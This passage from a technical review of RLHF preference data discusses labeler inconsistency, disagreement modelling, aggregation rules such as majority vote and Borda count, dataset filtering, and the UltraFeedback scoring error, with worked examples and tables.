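0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% tendency can be a real but weak preference. A developer therefore has to know how close the replies were before treating reversals as a sign of a poor labeler. One way is to include some pairs in which one reply is clearly better.

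Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing labelers 5–8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items after the first. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in the main text, but 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold. They do not explain the difference.

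Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical model answers. In the other 70, a labeler gave different scores to different answers, which does not show unstable preferences.

The researchers narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. These are much more convincing. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

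Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. However, the coding made this result very likely, because one of its questions was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The cases also can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

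In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. No prompt was repeated exactly, so the researchers compared labelers' ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of these pairs equivalent, and for those three, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One labeler gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Labelers as a group also rated the first request about 15 points higher, so some may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

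The paper's overall figure for PluriHarms, 240 inconsistent pairs out of 673, is weaker evidence because it includes four pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harm. By their classification, in about 106 of the 240 cases the labeler rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected a consistent labeler to do.

### Does removing inconsistent labelers remove noise?

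The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing the less consistent labelers flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they did not use the pairs. Instead, three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each labeler and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same labeler's ratings

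They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Labelers below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above it.

A high ratio can also mean that a labeler noticed real differences between prompts. Suppose five privacy prompts range from a question about where a public figure studied to a request for a stranger's home address. One labeler rates all five at 100, so the variance and the ratio are both zero. Another rates them 20, 30, 60, 90 and 100, in order of severity, for a variance of 1,000. If random sets of the second labeler's ratings vary by the same amount, the ratio is 1. The filter would favor the first labeler, although only the second distinguished between the prompts. Ratings also can't vary much when a labeler puts nearly everything in a theme close to 100, which could explain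 part of the link between consistency and harshness.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly sampled five labelers per prompt and checked whether most of their ratings fell above or below a cutoff of 50. Compared with sampling from all labelers, the majority result flipped on 17 prompts when they sampled only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they sampled only from the less consistent half. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%, or how many prompts would flip if the researchers dropped half of the labelers at random.

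Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among labelers who passed attention checks. They also found that age, politics and other traits predicted little of it, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance. The exact repeats in PRISM support their broader argument that some recorded answers are unstable. The filtering result mainly shows that majority labels depend on whose ratings a developer keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

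### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew and colleagues offer a more general way to separate real differences from noise. They treat a label as the visible result of an underlying tendency:

Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here Y* is the tendency of labeler i to give item j the correct label on occasion t, and μ_j is the item's true value. The other terms stand for the item's difficulty, the labeler's lasting habits and the circumstances of the moment. For matters of opinion, Chew and colleagues replace the shared true value with one for each labeler:

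μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The new term, δ_ij, is the difference between this labeler's view of the item and the general view. The table lists the records a researcher needs to estimate each source.

| Source | Example | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty (β) | A sarcastic remark confuses everyone | Several labelers' judgments of the same item |
| Labeler's habits (ρ) | One person regularly misses sarcasm | Labeler codes and many shared items; expertise and background help explain the habit |
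| Situational noise (σ) | A tired labeler presses the wrong button | The same person's repeated judgments, with session and time spent |
| Individual view (δ) | One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time | Repeated judgments of shared items, or labelers' later reviews of their own answers |

Few human feedback datasets combine labeler IDs, several people's judgments of the same item, and repeat judgments by the same person. HH-RLHF has one judgment per item and no labeler IDs, so a researcher can't tell whether a label reflects a difficult prompt, an unusual labeler, a lasting opinion or a momentary slip. Community Alignment has judgments from at least ten people on some prompts, linked to labeler IDs, which is enough to separate difficult prompts from unusual labelers. Without repeat judgments by the same person, however, a researcher can't tell a lasting opinion from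 a momentary slip.

Chew and colleagues demonstrated the approach on 500 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Four labelers explained each of their answers. Two months later they reviewed everyone's answers, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers treated the consensus as correct, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. This result is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. When they counted an error only if labelers later rejected their own answer, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items, and labelers often stood by answers that others had not given.

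Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a shared one, but their estimates look more mixed. By their criterion, individual truths should produce large differences between labelers, and between pairings of labeler and reviewer, compared with differences between items. The variances were 0.02 for labelers, 0.23 for pairings and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strict reviewers were. All the estimates that concern labelers are also imprecise because there were only four people.

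### AI-assisted and AI-generated answers

A labeler who works online can paste both replies into a chatbot and submit its choice. In their AAPOR course, Eckman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon and colleagues on the prevalence of AI agents in online samples, which is a concern for any developer that recruits labelers the same way. The label doesn't show that a chatbot was used, and dropping inconsistent labelers wouldn't help, because a chatbot may answer more consistently than a person. If several labelers use the same chatbot, their agreement will rise, and the dataset may look better than one that people labeled unaided.

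Openly displayed AI suggestions also influence people. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check suggested values for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from corporate reports. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to supply a correction when they rejected a value, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. Survey respondents similarly avoid answers that lead to extra questions. The bonus had no consistent effect. People skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favored automation.

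Beck and colleagues could count mistakes because the tables contained the right values. A developer who highlights the reply that an AI judge prefers usually has no correct answers to check the labels against, and labelers who all follow the highlight will agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when several people have seen the same suggestions. A reader who knows only that people made the final choices can't tell how independent those choices were.

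Replacing labelers with a disclosed AI judge makes it clear who answered, but the design of the labeling task still affects the answers. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the two questions came together or separately, whether the model received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

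Repeated runs with the same model and design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by 5.9 percentage points on average. An earlier study, described in the first section, found that prompt wording explained very little of the variation among AI judges. The findings are compatible because Reiter and colleagues changed the structure of the task but not the wording of the definitions.

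The AI labelers were also more sensitive to design than the people in Kern and colleagues' experiment. Without the designs that asked for confidence, the standard deviation of the offensive-language rate was 4.6 percentage points for AI and 3.3 for people, and for hate speech it was 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is rough, because the two groups saw different sets of designs, and the seven models included no Claude or Gemini model. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on the labels, so the effect on a finished system is unknown.

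People and AI models can react to the same change in opposite ways. Asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by about six percentage points among people and raised it by nearly three among the AI models. A developer that tests its instructions on people therefore has to test them again on the AI judge.

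## How several judgments become one label

Suppose five labelers compare two replies to the same prompt, and three choose A while two choose B. The developer needs a rule for turning the five judgments into training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models under five such rules, which the table applies to this example.

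| Rule | What the reward model receives | Score gap that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One win for A | Unlimited |
| Mean score | The average strength of preference | Depends on the ratings |
| Keep all five | Three wins for A, two for B | 0.41 in favor of A |
| Consensus only | Nothing | None |
| One labeler at random | One win, for A (60% chance) or B (40%) | Unlimited, in either direction |

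If the developer keeps all five judgments, three for A and two for B, and the reward model assigns probability p to a labeler picking A, the joint probability of the five choices is p³(1 − p)². The best fit is p = 0.6, where this probability is highest, and it corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The item also counts five times as much as one with a single judgment, unless the developer gives each judgment a fifth of the weight.

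Majority vote gives the reward model only one win for A. The best fit is then p = 1, which no finite gap can reach. In practice the gap stays finite, because training ends and the model must score other items with the same parameters, but a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote still produce the same label. Majority vote also underrepresents minority preferences. If 20% of people prefer B on a certain kind of item, B wins about 20% of individual judgments but only about 6% of majority votes among five randomly chosen people.

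Suppose three of five labelers prefer response A, and the developer uses the judgment of one labeler chosen at random. Each item's label looks certain, but A wins about 60% of the time over many similar items, so a reward model that generalizes across them can still learn the split. This method discards four-fifths of the judgments. HH-RLHF has only one judgment per item, so its labels can be treated in much the same way.

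The mean score takes strength of preference into account by counting "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 2, with a minus sign for B. If three labelers slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, the mean is (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2, in favor of A. If the two who prefer B do so strongly, the mean is (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2, and B wins despite having fewer votes. Rounding to the nearest point on the scale would turn both results into ties. The rule also assumes that labelers use the scale in the same way and that "much better" is worth exactly twice "slightly better".

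Requiring all labelers to agree removes divisive items, along with many that are much less divisive. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, five random labelers will be unanimous only about a third of the time, so the developer would drop about two-thirds of such pairs.

Even if the developer keeps all the judgments, later training can magnify the gap. A model that started out equally likely to give either reply would, at the optimum, give reply A rather than B about 98% of the time with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, and 60% of the time with τ = 1.

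### The case for majority vote

Majority vote works well when a comparison has a correct answer and labelers make independent mistakes. If each of five labelers is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Even then, a narrow vote is weak evidence. If the two answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a 5–0 vote has a nearly 99% chance of being right, but a 3–2 vote has only a 70% chance, the same as a single labeler. Developers therefore have a reason to record the vote count even if they believe each comparison has a correct answer.

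The benefit of majority voting depends on labelers making independent mistakes. If all five labelers believe the same confidently stated falsehood, their agreement adds nothing. Even when mistakes are independent, if a question is so misleading that each labeler is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

In *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of 135 hate-speech datasets, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) say that majority vote assumes that a true label is obtainable and desirable, and that consensus among labelers reflects it. They consider a single label appropriate when the developer wants everyone to apply the same rulebook, but counterproductive when the developer wants to record the range of opinion.

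Simple majority was the most common rule in their survey, used in 48 datasets. Another 27 used extra labelers to settle disagreements, eight used meetings, and nine left out the disputed items. In a few, a post counted as hateful once enough labelers had flagged it. "Majority vote" can also be an incomplete description, because most datasets that assigned only some of their labelers to each item used two per item, and two people who disagree have no majority. Wang and colleagues favor meetings because labelers can vote without examining why they disagree. However, meetings are slow, and a confident participant may sway the others.

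These counts come from hate-speech data, so they are weak evidence of how common each rule is in RLHF. Coyne finds that RLHF developers handle design choices such as aggregation in very different ways and often explain their reasons only partly or not at all.

### What labelers disagree about

Treating disagreement as noise is harder to justify if labelers mostly differ in taste. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets whose developers had released only aggregated labels. MultiPref has four judgments on each of 10,000 pairs of replies, and HelpSteer2 has three to five on each of 12,000. Labelers disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference.

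The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one pair, the replies to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts accounted for about a fifth of cases in each dataset. Factual errors and other defects in the replies, which labelers can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

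This is good evidence that much of the disagreement does not come from carelessness, but the exact shares are less certain. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the labelers, and they agreed only moderately with each other on what the causes were (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

They also trained reward models on the majority labels and on all the individual judgments. On MultiPref pairs where labelers agreed, the average probability that the model gave to its favored reply fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all judgments. A reward model that detected disagreement would give contested pairs smaller score gaps, but picking out contested pairs by their small gaps did slightly worse than chance with either kind of training. Keeping every judgment therefore made the model less confident in general but did not train it to detect disagreement. The gap of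 0.41 in the earlier example is the best fit for a single item considered alone, whereas a real reward model has to predict from the text whether people would disagree.

A reward model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each reply did better. It detected contested pairs moderately well (0.615 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and predicted individual choices about as accurately as the standard model. This method learns from the pattern of votes on each pair, so it can't be used on a release that contains only majority labels.

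### Majority labels in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined a similar problem in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Labelers disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only on whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The researchers interpret this as people drawing the line between offense and hatred in different places.

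The labelers also highlighted the words that justified their choices, which helps to test this interpretation. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed at this boundary, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of the disputes. The statistical test the researchers quote beside the 42.6% figure is less relevant, because it compares how often labelers disagreed about hateful, offensive and normal posts. It doesn't show that disputes are unusually concentrated at this boundary.

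They then trained three versions of BERT. One learned from majority labels and one from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 labelers, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
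| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate outputs | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Keeping more of the disagreement made the models less confident in their mistakes but no more accurate on disputed posts. Accuracy appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a model that gave the third labeler's answer would be marked wrong, and some drop in accuracy on disputed posts was inevitable. Averaging the separate outputs also merges the labelers' views again at the last step.

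Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labelers per post are too few to separate different standards from simple mistakes. They tested one type of model on one dataset and did not test an RLHF system. They hypothesize that reward models inherit the same false confidence, and the MultiPref results are more direct evidence for this.

Majority vote can under-represent some social groups, according to earlier evidence cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on disagreement in human feedback. But the connection between background and labels varies by task. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that age was the strongest demographic predictor of ratings for toxicity and offensiveness, and race for politeness. In a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, background predicted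 little, although labelers disagreed a great deal. Developers therefore can't assume that outvoted labelers share a demographic trait, and readers need labeler-level data to check whether they do.

### Pooling people inside the reward model

Training aggregates different people's preferences even when a dataset has only one judgment per item, because the reward model gives each answer one score, whoever judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as who the labeler was or which criterion they applied. They proved that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against each other answer, averaged over those answers.

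The proof relies on the fact that, at the best Bradley-Terry fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so the answers with the highest actual averages must get the highest scores.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of labelers who prefer each row's answer to each column's, and the fitted scores when A's score is set to zero.

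| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Sixty percent of labelers prefer answer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, but B gets the highest score because every labeler prefers B to C. The reward model predicts that about 58% of labelers would choose B over A, although only 40% would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an answer that wins every head-to-head comparison.

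If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A comes first. This step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). A wins two, B one and C none. The same opinions can therefore produce opposite rankings of A and B, depending on a preprocessing step that a technical report may not mention. Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem, because DPO changes how training represents the reward but not whose preferences count (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

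Both rankings are defensible. Borda favors broadly acceptable answers, and in the example nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Critics say it rewards bland answers. It can also encourage people to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

No rule can recover how strongly people feel from data that only record which response each labeler preferred. If half of the labelers value B three points above A and the other half value it one point below, B is better by one point on average. If half value B one point above A and the other half value it three points below, B is worse by one point on average. The labels split 50–50 in both cases, so the data look identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read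 about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

Pooling judgments is harmless if people's departures from the average opinion behave like the same random noise for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by their average value, as most developers would want. That assumption is plausible when people differ through slips of attention, but not when a particular kind of answer divides them.

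Siththaranjan and colleagues also used HH-RLHF to test the effect of mixing criteria. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The rate was 52.4% after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both. When a model trained on both predicted a range of scores for each reply, and the researchers compared the low ends of those ranges, the rate fell to 13.4% with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in the original dataset, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite criterion. They did this because reward models could otherwise infer from the prompt which criterion applied.

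### The same votes with different answers

In the three-answer example, B leads A by 0.31. If the developer never samples C, only the 60–40 comparison between A and B remains, and A leads by 0.41, even though no labeler has changed their mind about either answer.

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to appear. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general version, in which an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against whatever answers the developer happens to sample. If C makes up a share c of the sampled answers, and a comparison between two equivalent answers counts as half a win for each, then:

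Borda(B) − Borda(A) = 0.4c − 0.1(1 − c)

B ranks above A once C makes up more than 20% of the answers. Suppose a model generates nine answers, of which four are versions of A, four are versions of B and one is C. A ranks higher. If the model then generates two paraphrases of C, B ranks higher, even though the paraphrases add nothing new. Such near-duplicates are common because language models tend to express the same few answers in many wordings.

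Halpern and colleagues describe one proposed remedy, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. This makes the rewards more stable, but only relative to a chosen measure of similarity, which the developer would also have to report.

Both versions of the theorem assume unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models have limited data and use the same parameters to score all answers, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that some simple reward models can rank one answer below another even when every labeler prefers the first. The Borda result therefore describes what pooling does in principle but does not exactly predict what a particular model will do.

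"Majority vote" or "one judgment per item" is an incomplete description of how a developer combined preferences. Readers also need to know which answers labelers compared, how often each kind of answer appeared, how the developer paired them and whether it removed near-duplicates. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, which split each ranking into pairs, comes close to the theorem's assumption, apart from the dropped ties. A developer that mostly pairs answers of similar quality departs much further from that assumption and could get a different ranking from the same labelers.

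## Filtering and conversion before training

After combining the judgments, a developer must then choose which ones to keep and convert them into the format training requires. Every operation in the table discards some information, and readers can check an operation only if they know its rule and how much it removed.

| Operation | What training loses | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing labelers | All their judgments, including sound ones and uncommon views | The cutoff; the number of labelers and judgments removed |
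| Removing near-ties or disputed pairs | Evidence that people disagreed or saw little difference | The threshold; vote counts; removals by topic |
| Scoring pairs with an existing reward model | Choices which that model would not have predicted | The model, its training data and the cutoff; the score of every pair |
| Removing duplicates | Other answers to the same prompt; evidence of how often people ask it | The matching rule; which copy stays; the number removed |
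| Removing test questions | Practice on those questions, as intended | The benchmarks checked; the matching rule; the number of matches |
| Turning ratings into chosen-rejected pairs | Ties, separate criteria and the strength of preference | The formula; the rule for ties; how the developer picks the rejected answer |

Even removing duplicates requires judgment. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) merged five public preference datasets and kept one pair per prompt, although two of the datasets often had different answers to the same prompt. They considered the differences minor and mostly stylistic, but people can also differ in which style they prefer.

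The order in which filters are applied also affects which data enters training. Suppose three labelers compare ten pairs of answers. Ana and Ben agree on all ten, and Carl disagrees with them on four. The developer drops labelers who side with the majority less than 80% of the time, and also drops any pair on which the remaining labelers disagree. If the developer applies the labeler rule first, Carl is dropped and all ten pairs enter training. If the developer applies the pair rule first, the four disputed pairs are dropped, and Carl stays because he agrees with the others on the remaining six. The remaining labels are unanimous in both datasets, but only the first dataset includes the four disputed pairs.

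### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used public dataset labelled by GPT-4. It contains 63,967 prompts, each with four answers generated by models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated the four answers to each prompt together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it critiqued each answer on its own and gave that answer an overall score of up to 10.

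In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, studied the dataset while preparing to train a model called Notus. Its staff sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen answer and found answers with a 10 beside a very negative critique. In the GitHub issue *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) explained that answers that deserved the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, such as 10. In one critique quoted there, GPT-4 wrote that a model asked to play a customer service chatbot for Wells Fargo had "provided no output".

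The developers ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier to count the errors. About 1,800 rows combined a score of 10 with a negative critique, and Argilla's public estimate was about 2,000. These rows are around 3% of the prompts, but nearly a fifth of the 9,964 rows at the top of the scale. In that top group, higher scores went with more negative critiques (a correlation of −0.60). The count is approximate because the classifier also made mistakes, such as rating the "no output" critique as 99% positive.

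Hugging Face's H4 team had already used the overall scores to train Zephyr-7B-beta, and Argilla found the same mismatch in Zephyr's training file. An answer with a mistaken 10 would usually become the chosen one, so Zephyr probably learned to prefer some very poor answers. Argilla also lists Tulu among the models that used UltraFeedback, but doesn't specify which scores Tulu used.

Cui and colleagues trained their main reward model on the average of the four ratings, so this error would not have affected it. A version trained on the overall scores was slightly less accurate on four sets of human preferences (69.9% against 71.0%). They suggest that GPT-4 judged better when it rated separate qualities and saw the answers side by side. The error could also explain the difference if they trained that version on the faulty scores.

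Argilla's developers proposed dividing the faulty scores by 10. For Notus, however, the company dropped the overall scores and chose the answer with the highest mean rating, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The faulty rows can explain the change for only about 3% of all prompts, so nearly all the changes came from the new conversion rule.

According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Notus and Zephyr differ only in their preference data. Notus scored 91.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and 7.30 on another, MT-Bench, while Zephyr scored 90.6% and 7.34. Changing half of the chosen answers had little effect on these benchmarks, perhaps because many of the old and new choices were about equally good. Argilla changed the conversion rule and avoided the error at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

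### Different pairs from the same ratings

Suppose GPT-4 rates two answers to a question about combining medicines. Answer A is detailed but overconfident, while answer B is more careful.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |

Answer A has the higher overall score, but answer B has the higher mean. The two answers tie if the developer gives double weight to instruction-following and helpfulness. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of UltraFeedback's labels, makes the same point about conflicts between helpfulness and safety, where a single chosen-rejected label has to favor one of them.

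The number of pairs also depends on the conversion rule. The four answers to each prompt form six pairs, so UltraFeedback could supply 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues used 340,025 for their reward model, probably because the remaining 11% were ties. The common version with one pair per prompt also needs a rule for picking the rejected answer from the other three. Djuhera and colleagues note that the chosen and rejected answers sometimes have the same score, which makes the label arbitrary.

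In the HelpSteer2 dataset, people rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Djuhera and colleagues had to choose their own conversion rule for it, and they used mean scores. A plain mean counts verbosity in an answer's favor, so ratings that describe length can become a preference for longer answers.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

Cui and colleagues disclosed in their paper that their data included every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They also searched for runs of 13 matching words between the data and a few chat test sets, removed 48 matches, and advised other developers to check for overlap with their own benchmarks.

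Argilla trained Notus without knowing that its training data contained TruthfulQA questions. After researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed them out, Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA scores of both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. The overlap was public, but a user who had only the data file could easily miss it.

The problem persists in later research. Djuhera and colleagues list TruthfulQA as one of UltraFeedback's sources and also use it as one of their 14 benchmarks. When they filtered UltraFeedback, a Llama model's average score rose by 1.46 points. Without TruthfulQA, the gain is about 1.23 points, so the overlap doesn't explain most of the gain.

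### Models trained before and after filtering

For that experiment, Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair in five datasets with an existing reward model, FsfairX. In the four general-purpose datasets, its scores matched the labels for only 70–80% of pairs. They then trained two models with DPO, once on each full dataset and once on only its matching pairs. The table gives the average scores on the 14 benchmarks.

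| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Llama 3.1 8B, filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B, full | Qwen 2.5 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the filter helps on these benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge, reasoning, math, code and instruction-following. None of them tests when a model should refuse a request.

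A stricter reward filter did worse on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs with a large reward gap, Llama's scores on two groups of benchmarks fell by 0.2 and 1.5 points. The scores rose by 0.5 and 0.4 points when they kept every pair on which the reward model agreed with the label.

Filtering can also change a dataset's subject matter. For their first merged dataset, they kept well-written prompts with high-scoring answers. Information-seeking prompts made up 31% of the result, compared with 38% of TuluDPO, its largest source, and reasoning prompts fell from 9% to 6%. The merged dataset did worse than TuluDPO on instruction-following and code, so they added 20,000 pairs back. The final version had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and raised Llama's average from 53.96 to 56.04.

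Small differences between cleaning rules can have large effects. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods, some of which used a committee of six reward models. One method removed a pair if more than half of the committee rejected its label, and another removed it only if all six did. Yeh and Li also tested reversing the labels that the majority rejected. They trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a reward model.

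| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove if all reject | Remove if most reject | Reverse if most reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.28 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.05 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 3.27 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule nearly halved the score and the majority rule raised it by a third. This is odd because the majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes, plus others. Unstable training may be part of the reason, so the exact scores are uncertain. The result still shows that "filtered with six reward models" is too vague a description for another team to follow.

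The largest recent project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reduced 40 million public pairs to 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the smaller set averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a test on an early version of the data, adding filtered pairs improved on the starting model, but adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not.

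In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. The gain also depended on how people checked the pairs. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised a reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. With guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools, annotators raised it to 74.2.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork also reversed the labels of some discarded pairs and put them back, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6. In Yeh and Li's experiments, reversing labels usually made results worse. The Skywork team had more evidence that the original labels were wrong. It also trained reward models, whereas Yeh and Li trained a chat model that first learned to imitate the chosen answers, so a reversed label would have taught it to imitate an answer the original judge had rejected.

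There is also evidence that wrong labels often do limited damage. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels at random and found that reward models kept most of their accuracy until 30–40% were wrong. With 30% reversed, models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. But they became less confident, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If 90% of people prefer answer A and errors reverse 30% of the labels, A still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, but the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66. UltraFeedback's errors were not random, however, because they gave top scores to very poor answers.

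### Reward models that select data for their successors

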